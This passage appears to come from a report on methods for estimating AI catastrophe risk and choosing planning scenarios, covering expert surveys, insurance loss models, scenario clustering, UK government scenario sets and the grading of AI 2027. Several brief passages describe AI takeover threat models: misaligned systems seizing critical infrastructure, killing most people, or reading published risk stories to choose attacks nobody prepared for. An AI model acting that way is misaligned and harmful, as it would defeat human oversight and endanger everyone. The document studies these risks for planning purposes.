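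In *Eli's review of Is power seeking AI an existential risk*, the forecaster Eli Lifland suspected that Carlsmith pushed his risk estimates down by asking what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland preferred to ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That framing can push estimates up in the same way. If safety required five achievements with an 80% chance each, multiplying those chances would give a 33% chance of success and a 67% chance of failure.

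In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism but replied that not splitting a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true. Carlsmith also pointed to an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. Comparing these versions seems a sensible test, because an estimate that changes greatly with the framing deserves less trust than one that stays about the same, whether the estimate is high or low.

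Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because more has to come true, but psychologists have found that detail can make the story feel more likely. If a story has ten independent details, each with an even chance, the chance of all ten is about one in a thousand. Such a story can still be useful for planning because it usually stands for a class of similar events, and a planner needs the probability of the class. But several stories can stand for the same class. A planner who writes ten stories about attacks on ten different cities, and gives each the probability of an attack on any city, will count the same risk ten times.

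### Asking experts to divide the probability

Surveys can cover more routes to catastrophe than one analyst's chain of reasoning. The 2021 *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, collected answers from 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five explanations and an "other" category. The five explanations were a takeover by a superintelligent system, a takeover by many influence-seeking systems, a gradual loss of control as AI pursued goals that were easy to measure, war, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

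These answers give each scenario's share of the total risk, but not the size of that total. If a scenario's share is 20%, someone who puts the total risk at 5% would give that scenario a 1% chance, while someone who puts it at 50% would give it a 10% chance. The shares can still help these two people agree on how to divide a fixed research budget.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked for absolute probabilities instead. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each of the 24 risks.

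For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this twice. "Business as usual" meant that governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" meant that they made practical, cost-effective efforts. The average chances of catastrophe for some of the risks were:

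| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With new measures, only five did: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

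Saeri and colleagues warn against adding these figures up and concluding that some catastrophe is nearly certain. They did not assess the chance that at least one of the catastrophes occurs, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. If the 24 risks were independent, the figures with mitigations would imply at least about an 80% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030, but if the catastrophes tended to occur together, that chance could be as low as 12%, the highest single figure. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong to two of them.

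"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of harm in this study, starting at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A $100 billion loss is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output and far from human extinction. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments gave a chance of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, such as 800 million deaths.

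The experts' estimates may also be biased upwards. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as in the 2022 tournament. Having people rate the risks they specialise in could also raise the estimates.

The drop between the two columns may be the most useful result for planners, but it is hard to interpret. The phrase "pragmatic mitigations" was not tied to a particular policy, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a licensing law. The most dangerous risks may have dropped more because they are easier to reduce, or only because they started higher. Saeri and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations, and they did not ask which countermeasures would work.

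### Scenarios nobody has listed

Analysts can assign a probability only to an event that somebody has thought of. Barrett and Baum put "other" nodes in their tree, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave respondents an "other" category. Such categories remind analysts not to let the listed scenarios add up to 100%, but no one can test a countermeasure against a scenario that hasn't been specified.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for shrinking that category. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. One team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe from the third group, which moves it into the second. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers publish the story with an updated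 estimate of the total risk, and start again.

The US Treasury already does something like this for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the exact time, the amount of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind direction, so each insurer could work out which of its customers would be inside the contaminated area.

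Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random, and the total loss over t years is the sum of the losses from the N events that occur in that time:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

expected loss per year = λ × ξ

Here Z₁ is the loss from the first event, λ is the average number of events per year, and ξ is the average loss per event. For catastrophes that have happened, analysts estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the years of observation and ξ by averaging the losses, while for imagined catastrophes the underwriters supply both estimates.

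Suppose they expect an AI-enabled attack on power grids once in 200 years, at a cost of $400 billion. The expected loss is 0.005 × $400 billion = $2 billion a year. An analyst who relies on history will miss some or all of this. If π is the share of the imagined risk that such an analyst picks up anyway, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by:

shortfall = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

If π is a quarter, the shortfall is $1.5 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues show that the analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. If every attack costs $400 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is √(0.005 × 400²), or about $28 billion, 14 times the average. An insurer holding $2 billion would do well in most years but go bankrupt after a single attack.

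The shortfall formula measures the gap between the historical analyst's estimate and the underwriters' estimates. It does not prove that speculation gets closer to the truth, because Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about losses cancel out on average. Nobody can check this assumption for events that have never happened. If underwriters consistently overestimate frightening events, each new story adds to the error.

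Their main protection against this is to separate the storytellers from the underwriters. Storytellers have an incentive to make a catastrophe gripping, but underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues admit that this fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the storytellers, especially in early rounds, when one inflated estimate can dominate the total and lead a regulator to ban a technology. Better-informed underwriters would help, but it is unclear where to find people with experience of pricing AI catastrophes.

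The simple model also treats events as independent. Attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, and damage to power grids would spread to finance and transport. Expected losses from different catastrophes can still be added together when the catastrophes are linked, but the worst years become much worse than the model implies. A misaligned AI that had read the published stories might also avoid the attacks people had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, although fewer people could then improve them.

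The stories can reveal useful countermeasures even without numbers. Carpenter and colleagues want each one to include at least one step where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In their example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, a suspicious request to the system could prompt security agencies to check laboratories that hold the ingredients. However many rounds are run, the routine gives no estimate of how many catastrophes remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues note that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident and assume that few remain.

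### Whether rough probabilities help

Critics of rough probabilities can point to much of this evidence. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled in a year, the survey respondents distrusted their own answers, and Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. A number such as 12% looks like a measurement, and readers may treat it as one long after they forget how the experts produced it.

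Some risks can be estimated from past records. Critch and Krueger argue that because nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, a standard formula for events that have never occurred gives a chance of at most about 1/102, or 1%, that it will do so in the next century. There is no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people.

Barrett and Baum reply that uncertain parameters are a reason to quantify the risk carefully. Planners who avoid numbers still rely on rough judgements of probability, and written estimates at least let critics identify the step they dispute.

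A range makes the uncertainty harder to overlook. Varying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first five steps by ten percentage points gave totals from 1.8% to 12%. The whole range is above the 1% threshold in the earlier cost example. A 5% threshold would fall inside the range, which would leave the decision open but show that more research on the disputed steps could settle it. The ends of a range are judgements too, and people usually make their ranges too narrow.

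Conditional probabilities let people set aside disagreements that do not affect the decision. Carlsmith's last three steps multiply to about 25%, which is the chance of catastrophe if the first three steps happen. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both accept that figure and support preparing for the fourth step. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues' experts gave one answer for the case where governments act and another for the case where they do not, so they did not have to predict which would happen. Conditional estimates work less well where people disagree about the mechanism, as they do over how hard alignment is. Analysts then do better to report each camp's estimate separately, as with the scores in cross-impact balance.

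## Choosing central and representative scenarios

A scenario space often holds far more scenarios than anyone can plan for, so analysts pick one central scenario or a small representative set. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, point out that people can pay close attention to only a few scenarios, and that testing policies in each one takes computing time.

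### What "central" can mean

Planners who ask for "the central scenario" may mean the likeliest one, the one closest on average to all the others, or the one that combines the likelier value of each dimension. Suppose the analysts in the invented example give their six scenarios these probabilities:

| Scenario | Values | Probability | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | slow, hold, cooperation | 0.10 | 1.70 |
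| S2 | slow, hold, rivalry | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| S3 | slow, fail, cooperation | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| S4 | slow, fail, rivalry | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| S5 | fast, hold, rivalry | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| S6 | fast, fail, rivalry | 0.15 | 1.30 |

The distance between two scenarios is the number of dimensions in which they differ. S1 and S2 differ only in the relations between states, so they are 1 apart, while S1 and S6 differ in all three dimensions and are 3 apart. The last column averages a scenario's distances from all six, weighted by probability. For S2 the sum is:

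(0.10 × 1) + (0.15 × 0) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) = 1.10

S5 is the most likely scenario, but it has a 70% chance of not happening. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even the most probable scenario in a set is unlikely to happen as predicted. S5's rank also depends on how finely the analysts divide the future. If they split it into a version where companies lead AI development and a version where governments do, at 15% each, S4 would become the most likely at 20%, even though the analysts' beliefs had not changed.

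*Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (Schubert and Rousseeuw, 2020) defines a medoid as the member of a group with the smallest average distance to the other members. We weight the distances because the scenarios are not equally likely, and S2 then has the smallest average. Without the weights, S2 and S4 tie. Alignment methods work in S2 but fail in S4, so planners who do not assign probabilities cannot tell from distances alone whether alignment works in their central scenario.

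S2 also has the likelier value on each dimension. Progress is slow with probability 0.55, alignment methods hold with probability 0.55, and the leading states are rivals with probability 0.80. This combination is the medoid because the distance between scenarios is a sum over dimensions. S2's mean distance is therefore the sum of the probabilities that each of its values is wrong, 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.10, and choosing the likelier value on each dimension minimizes each of these probabilities.

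The medoid can differ from the combination of likelier values when that combination is not in the space. Suppose there are three safeguards and three equally likely scenarios, and exactly one safeguard fails in each scenario, a different one each time. Each safeguard holds in two of the three scenarios, so the likelier values describe a future in which all three hold, which has no chance of happening. A medoid avoids this problem because it has to be one of the scenarios in the space.

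Alignment methods hold in both S5 and S2, but they have a 45% chance of failing. A government that planned only for a central scenario, in any of these three senses, would have no plan for that failure. The most severe case, S6, is as likely as S2.

### Clustering around medoids

One way to pick several scenarios is to divide the space into clusters and take the medoid of each. Schubert and Rousseeuw describe the standard procedure:

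1. Choose the scenario with the smallest total distance to all the others.
2. Add the scenario that most reduces the total distance from each scenario to its nearest chosen one, and repeat until the set has the required size.
3. Try exchanging each chosen scenario for each unchosen one, and make the exchange that reduces the total most.
4. Repeat the third step until no exchange helps.

In the invented example, with distances weighted by probability and two scenarios to choose, the procedure starts with S2. Adding S5 lowers the mean distance to the nearest chosen scenario from 1.10 to 0.65. Replacing S2 with S3 then lowers it to 0.60, and no further exchange helps. The procedure therefore ends with S3 and S5, though S4 and S5 would score equally well. S2 is the best single scenario, but it is not in the best pair.

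S3 now represents S1, S3 and S4, which have a combined probability of 40%, and S5 represents S2, S5 and S6, which have a combined probability of 60%. Energy planners weight scenarios this way. *Can occupant behaviors affect urban energy planning?* (2023) describes a study that reduced 1,000 scenarios to 10 and gave each one a probability equal to its cluster's share of the total.

K-means, the algorithm that Kilian and colleagues used, represents a cluster by its average. An average of energy scenarios smooths out the swings that a planner needs to prepare for. *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* (2021) notes that the average may also not match any original scenario, whereas a medoid is always one of them.

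The procedure can miss the best set because it stops when no single exchange improves the current one, and the user has to choose the number of clusters. For catastrophic risk, a greater worry is that clustering hides rare and severe scenarios. In the example, S5 represents S6 because they differ in only one dimension, but that dimension is whether alignment methods work. *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering* discusses an alternative that groups scenarios that call for similar decisions. It would probably separate S5 from S6, because the power to shut down AI systems quickly would be far more valuable to a government in S6.

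### Choosing for spread

Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, object to sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and to sets that mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Their method, Scenario Diversity Analysis, looks for the set whose members differ most from one another. Eker and Kwakkel give the score that such a search tries to maximise:

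diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × mean distance

Both distances are between pairs of scenarios in the set, and w, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of the mean. The analysts decide how many scenarios they want, score every possible set of that size and keep the set with the highest score.

The highest-scoring pairs are S1–S6 and S3–S5, which each differ in all three dimensions. Sets of three show why the score includes the smallest distance. Ten of the 20 possible trios have a mean distance of 2, the highest possible, but eight of those ten include two scenarios that differ in only one dimension. In the other two trios, S1–S4–S5 and S2–S3–S6, every pair differs in two dimensions.

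The score does not distinguish between these two trios, although only one contains S6. Planners concerned with catastrophe can add a rule that favours severity. Mengesha and colleagues did this for four kinds of AI threat: power concentration, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. When several scenarios fitted, they kept the most severe. Before measuring diversity, Eker and Kwakkel kept only the scenarios in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combined diversity with a search for scenarios in which a proposed policy fails.

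A widely spread set of scenarios can still leave out some values of a dimension. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, therefore require every value to appear at least once. They keep the most consistent combinations, perhaps the top 1,000, then find the smallest set that covers every value, making its least consistent member as consistent as possible. In their example of an electricity company, six dimensions give 1,728 combinations. Three of the dimensions have four values each, so the company needs at least four scenarios. Seeve and Vilkkumaa also used the method to build scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

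It is unclear how much diversity a set needs. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues applied their method to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that they were not maximally diverse. In a later study, Carlsen and Talebian found that the sets they assessed did relatively well, and suggested that adding scenarios may cover more futures but also add redundancy. The diversity score also ignores probability, so S1 and S6 would score just as highly if S1 had one chance in a million.

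### The British government's five scenarios

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed a set of AI scenarios for officials to test policies against. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how GO-Science chose them with input from more than 70 experts. The team listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. It gave each group two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It called this simplification unrealistic but necessary.

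A consistency check cut the 32 combinations to 13. Experts voted to help pick five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", and the team wrote a full story for each. It also scored them from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | Capability | Use | Safety | Cooperation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
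| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so officials could not use this set to test how a policy would perform in a world with a strong AI treaty. GO-Science left out mostly benign futures because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers a problem to solve. It also assumed no new action by the UK government, so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. The team worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and acknowledged that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

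A new set followed in June 2026. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates the loss of jobs from the use of AI, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each on a five-point scale. It arranges five rewritten scenarios by the pace of progress:

| Pace of progress to 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| slows | Slow Burn | limited use and disruption, with most harms contained |
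| slows | Open Frontier | freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| continues | Augmented Growth | people stay involved in most tasks, and allies share safety standards |
| continues | Transformation Economy | AI displaces many office workers, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| takes off | Take-Off | misaligned systems gain control of critical systems during an arms race |

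The new scenario is Augmented Growth, which GO-Science added to balance risks with opportunities. To make room, it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, the successor to Knife's Edge, because both had covered the risk of misaligned AI.

Those two scenarios were far apart in their 2023 scores, though. Their differences across the five columns add up to 11 points, the second-largest gap among the ten pairs, so a program selecting for diversity would probably have kept both. This was partly a scoring problem, since GO-Science lowered the safety score for Knife's Edge from 4 to 1 when it turned the scenario into Take-Off. A diversity score is only as good as the descriptions it is based on, and people who read the full stories may notice similarities that the scores don't reflect.

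The merger also left the 2026 set without a scenario that combines very high capability with low use, as Unpredictable Advanced AI did. GO-Science acknowledges that the new scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more, and that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. In that case, a countermeasure that worked through the companies deploying AI would reach few systems, and the most dangerous ones might still be inside a handful of laboratories.

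### From 512 combinations to five stories

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The think tank started in 2024 with 25 factors, which it calls parameters, that could change major decisions about AI. It removed factors that it judged to work mainly through others, such as a public backlash or a global economic crisis, and factors that it saw mainly as results, such as job losses. That left nine yes-or-no questions:

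- Do AI agents reliably do economically useful work?
- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does a known method keep AI aligned even when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the US less than a year ahead of China?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Are the weights of a very large model public, so that anyone can run it?
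- Are the US and China in an escalating race?
- Is there a binding international safety agreement?

Nine such questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team examined answers in pairs and threes, and discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it expected governments to treat AI as a top security priority only once such research was speeding up progress. But governments might also race because they expect automated research soon. The team also discarded futures with neither automated research nor a dependable alignment method, including futures much like S3 and S4, because it thought weaker systems make misalignment less pressing.

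The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, a number it chose to avoid overwhelming readers. When changing one answer left the story and its policy lessons much the same, the team folded that version into another scenario. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The team had assumed, for example, that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but the experts persuaded it to add an ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without war.

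The five published scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving them probabilities but decided against it, to keep attention on each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

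The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but less relevant to policy than futures with misuse. This rule alone excludes 128 of the 512 combinations, because any given pair of yes-or-no answers appears in a quarter of them. It also makes a ban on powerful open models look better than it should, because no scenario shows what people would lose under a ban if the models turned out to be mostly harmless.

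The final stories don't follow the rule completely. In "A bright winter", one ending of Plateau, free models keep AI cheap and large organisations withstand a rise in cybercrime. But AI progress has stalled in that story, so we learn little from it about what happens when the open models are very powerful.

### Who does the choosing

Neither study calculated how diverse its set was. The British shortlist of 13 allowed 1,287 different sets of five, few enough for a computer to score them all. Voters can consider things that a formula ignores, such as whether a story would hold an official's attention, but the result depends on who takes part. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry to keep commercial interests from influencing the result, which also excluded some of the people who know the systems best. It acknowledges that its group may have underrepresented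 some perspectives.

A selection of scenarios can lean heavily towards one threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Homeland Security Council wrote 15 national scenarios for emergency planning. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear bomb, anthrax, plague, nerve gas and a cyberattack, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2005). The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The set left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, as well as industrial and transport accidents.

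The officials left out events for which the country already had well-tested responses, and events that needed only some of the capabilities another scenario required. They had plenty of data on natural disasters but very little on terrorism, so they chose scenarios by their consequences rather than their probability. They said the list was the smallest set of credible scenarios that covered the range of responses the country might need, and was never a ranking of risks.

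That is a sensible way to build a list of needs. From the 15 scenarios, the Department of Homeland Security derived more than 1,600 tasks and narrowed them to about 300 critical ones. But counting the scenarios in which something helps is a poor way to set priorities. Equipment that helps only in terrorist attacks could be useful in 12 of the 15 scenarios, while equipment that helps only in natural disasters could be useful in three at most, even if floods and storms strike every year. State and local officials questioned both the plausibility of the scenarios and how many involved terrorism. Fire, police and medical services complained that federal grants focused too heavily on terrorism, and asked for equipment they could also use in more common emergencies.

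Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast a month after GAO's report. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted that people would argue for years over how far the department's policies had helped or hindered the response. Katrina alone cannot show that the choice of scenarios did harm, because a major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios and GAO had found that the department's general response plans covered all kinds of hazard.

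### One scenario in depth

A single central scenario still has advantages. Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that people find it hard to compare many qualitatively different scenarios. With only one scenario, writers also have time to work through it month by month, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*. They might then discover, for example, that a step in the plan relies on a law that parliament has not passed. A common scenario also helps departments coordinate. If the health ministry prepares for S1 and the defence ministry for S6, both may be counting on the same few AI specialists. For similar reasons, GO-Science wants departments to use its whole set of scenarios as a shared baseline.

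Readers may forget, though, that the central scenario is only one possibility. Guivarch et al. (2016) quote a warning by Morgan and Keith that added detail makes it harder for people to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Publishing several scenarios only partly helps, because readers may take the middle one for a forecast. GO-Science declined to estimate likelihoods, but its 2026 set has a slow path, a fast path and a middle path on which current trends continue, and a busy official could easily plan for the middle one.

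Eker and Kwakkel tested what planners lose by designing policies for a single scenario. They used an invented town that must decide how much pollution to release into its lake each year. A computer searched for good policies under one reference scenario, then under several scenarios chosen because they were diverse and had bad outcomes. The second search found more robust policies and a wider range of trade-offs between the town's goals. This was one simplified problem, and the researchers had a computer model of the lake, whereas people planning for AI risk have no comparable model. But the explanation for the result probably applies more widely. A policy that comes a close second in the reference scenario may do much better in other scenarios, and a search confined to the reference scenario will discard it.

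Scenarios that share an opening offer a compromise. The Centre for Future Generations gave some of its stories the same early years and had them diverge at a particular event. If the shared years are fairly predictable, departments could work from one detailed account up to that event and prepare for several outcomes after it. A government could also write its common plan for S2 and then test it against S6. For the test to work, S6 needs as much detail as S2, including which systems fail and who has the authority to shut them off.

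## How AI scenarios have compared with events

A detailed scenario makes dozens of specific predictions that anyone can compare with events. A set of scenarios is harder to grade, because its writers never said that any particular one would happen.

### A story written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He correctly predicted that models would write out their reasoning before answering, that developers would spend more computing power on each answer, that governments would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would pay $100 million for a single training run. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his later collaborator Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the story a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

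Kokotajlo and his collaborators accept that the story got many things wrong. For example, it gave a large role to AI-written propaganda, but one of them, quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts, acknowledges that such propaganda has been less effective than feared. They are also judging their own side's work, and people remember this story partly because it did well. A fair test would score every AI scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

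### How the authors of AI 2027 chose their path

Kokotajlo's sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes AI systems that speed up AI research in 2026 and almost fully automate coding in early 2027. China then steals the leading American company's model, and by the end of 2027 AI far surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, it decides not to, and misaligned AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer approach, which works.

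The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 55% chance that superhuman AI won't arrive before 2030.

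The team kept the dates because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. A detailed scenario can therefore be outdated, even in its authors' view, by the time it is published.

Lifland also describes a problem with writing down the most likely event at every step. Such a scenario never includes a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month, yet the chance of at least one such event in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. He thinks the team should probably have included more surprises.

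The team considered the race ending more likely. It wrote the second ending to show what success might involve and to avoid seeming too confident. For a while it tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but could not make the international politics realistic. That difficulty may be more useful to a planner than the date in the title, because it suggests that a short slowdown by one company is enough only if alignment is fairly easy.

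### Grading AI 2027

An early review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. These were the easiest ones to verify. In February 2026 the team published its own, more detailed assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
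| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Growth in computing power | rapid | mostly on pace |

The team estimated that progress on the 15 quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how the measures are weighted. Seven of them concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category before averaging across categories. A plain average of all 15 gave 75%, and the median was 84%.

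Some individual scores are also hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. By this measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as the team's original model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the team's published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

AI's effect on the speed of AI research scored 17%. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributes this mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scenario has AI's speed-up of research rising from 1.2 to 1.5 times, but the true figures are 1.05 and 1.25. The real increase of 0.2 is two thirds of the predicted 0.3. But measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.2, the increase is only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

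Most of the qualitative predictions came true. AI agents became useful to programmers but remained unreliable, and personal assistants that could order a meal or book a trip struggled to attract users.

When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, it put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, which were among the least accurate. By then the scenario had also begun to diverge from political events. In a chapter set in mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and gives computing power a very high priority, but the team saw no sign of this. The team's largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

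### The authors change their forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

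A much larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

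All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

This is a big conclusion to draw from one report about one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the figure were 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the world might not be ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues checked the result with several other methods, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several of these methods relied on the same report or on Anthropic's own figures.

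Correcting a scenario by simply stretching its timeline can also mislead. In February the team reasoned that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the surge from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved the window to mid-2028 to mid-2030. This approach assumes that the ratio of actual to predicted pace stays constant, which is unlikely if AI is speeding up AI research.

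*AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, but most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. Someone who planned around *AI 2027* would probably have been better prepared for the autumn of 2026 than someone who relied on the superforecasters.

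Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November update goes slightly too far and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He still rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that fails if AI takes longer.

### The British scenarios three years on

GO-Science wrote its first five scenarios in 2023 to describe 2030, so events have not yet confirmed or refuted them. But some now look much harder to reach, including AI Disappoints, which had the lowest possible score for capability. In its 2026 report, GO-Science cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks the best models complete about half the time grew about 180-fold, from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The measure covers only one kind of work, but AI would now have to stop improving almost immediately, or governments would have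 to hold it back, for 2030 to resemble AI Disappoints.

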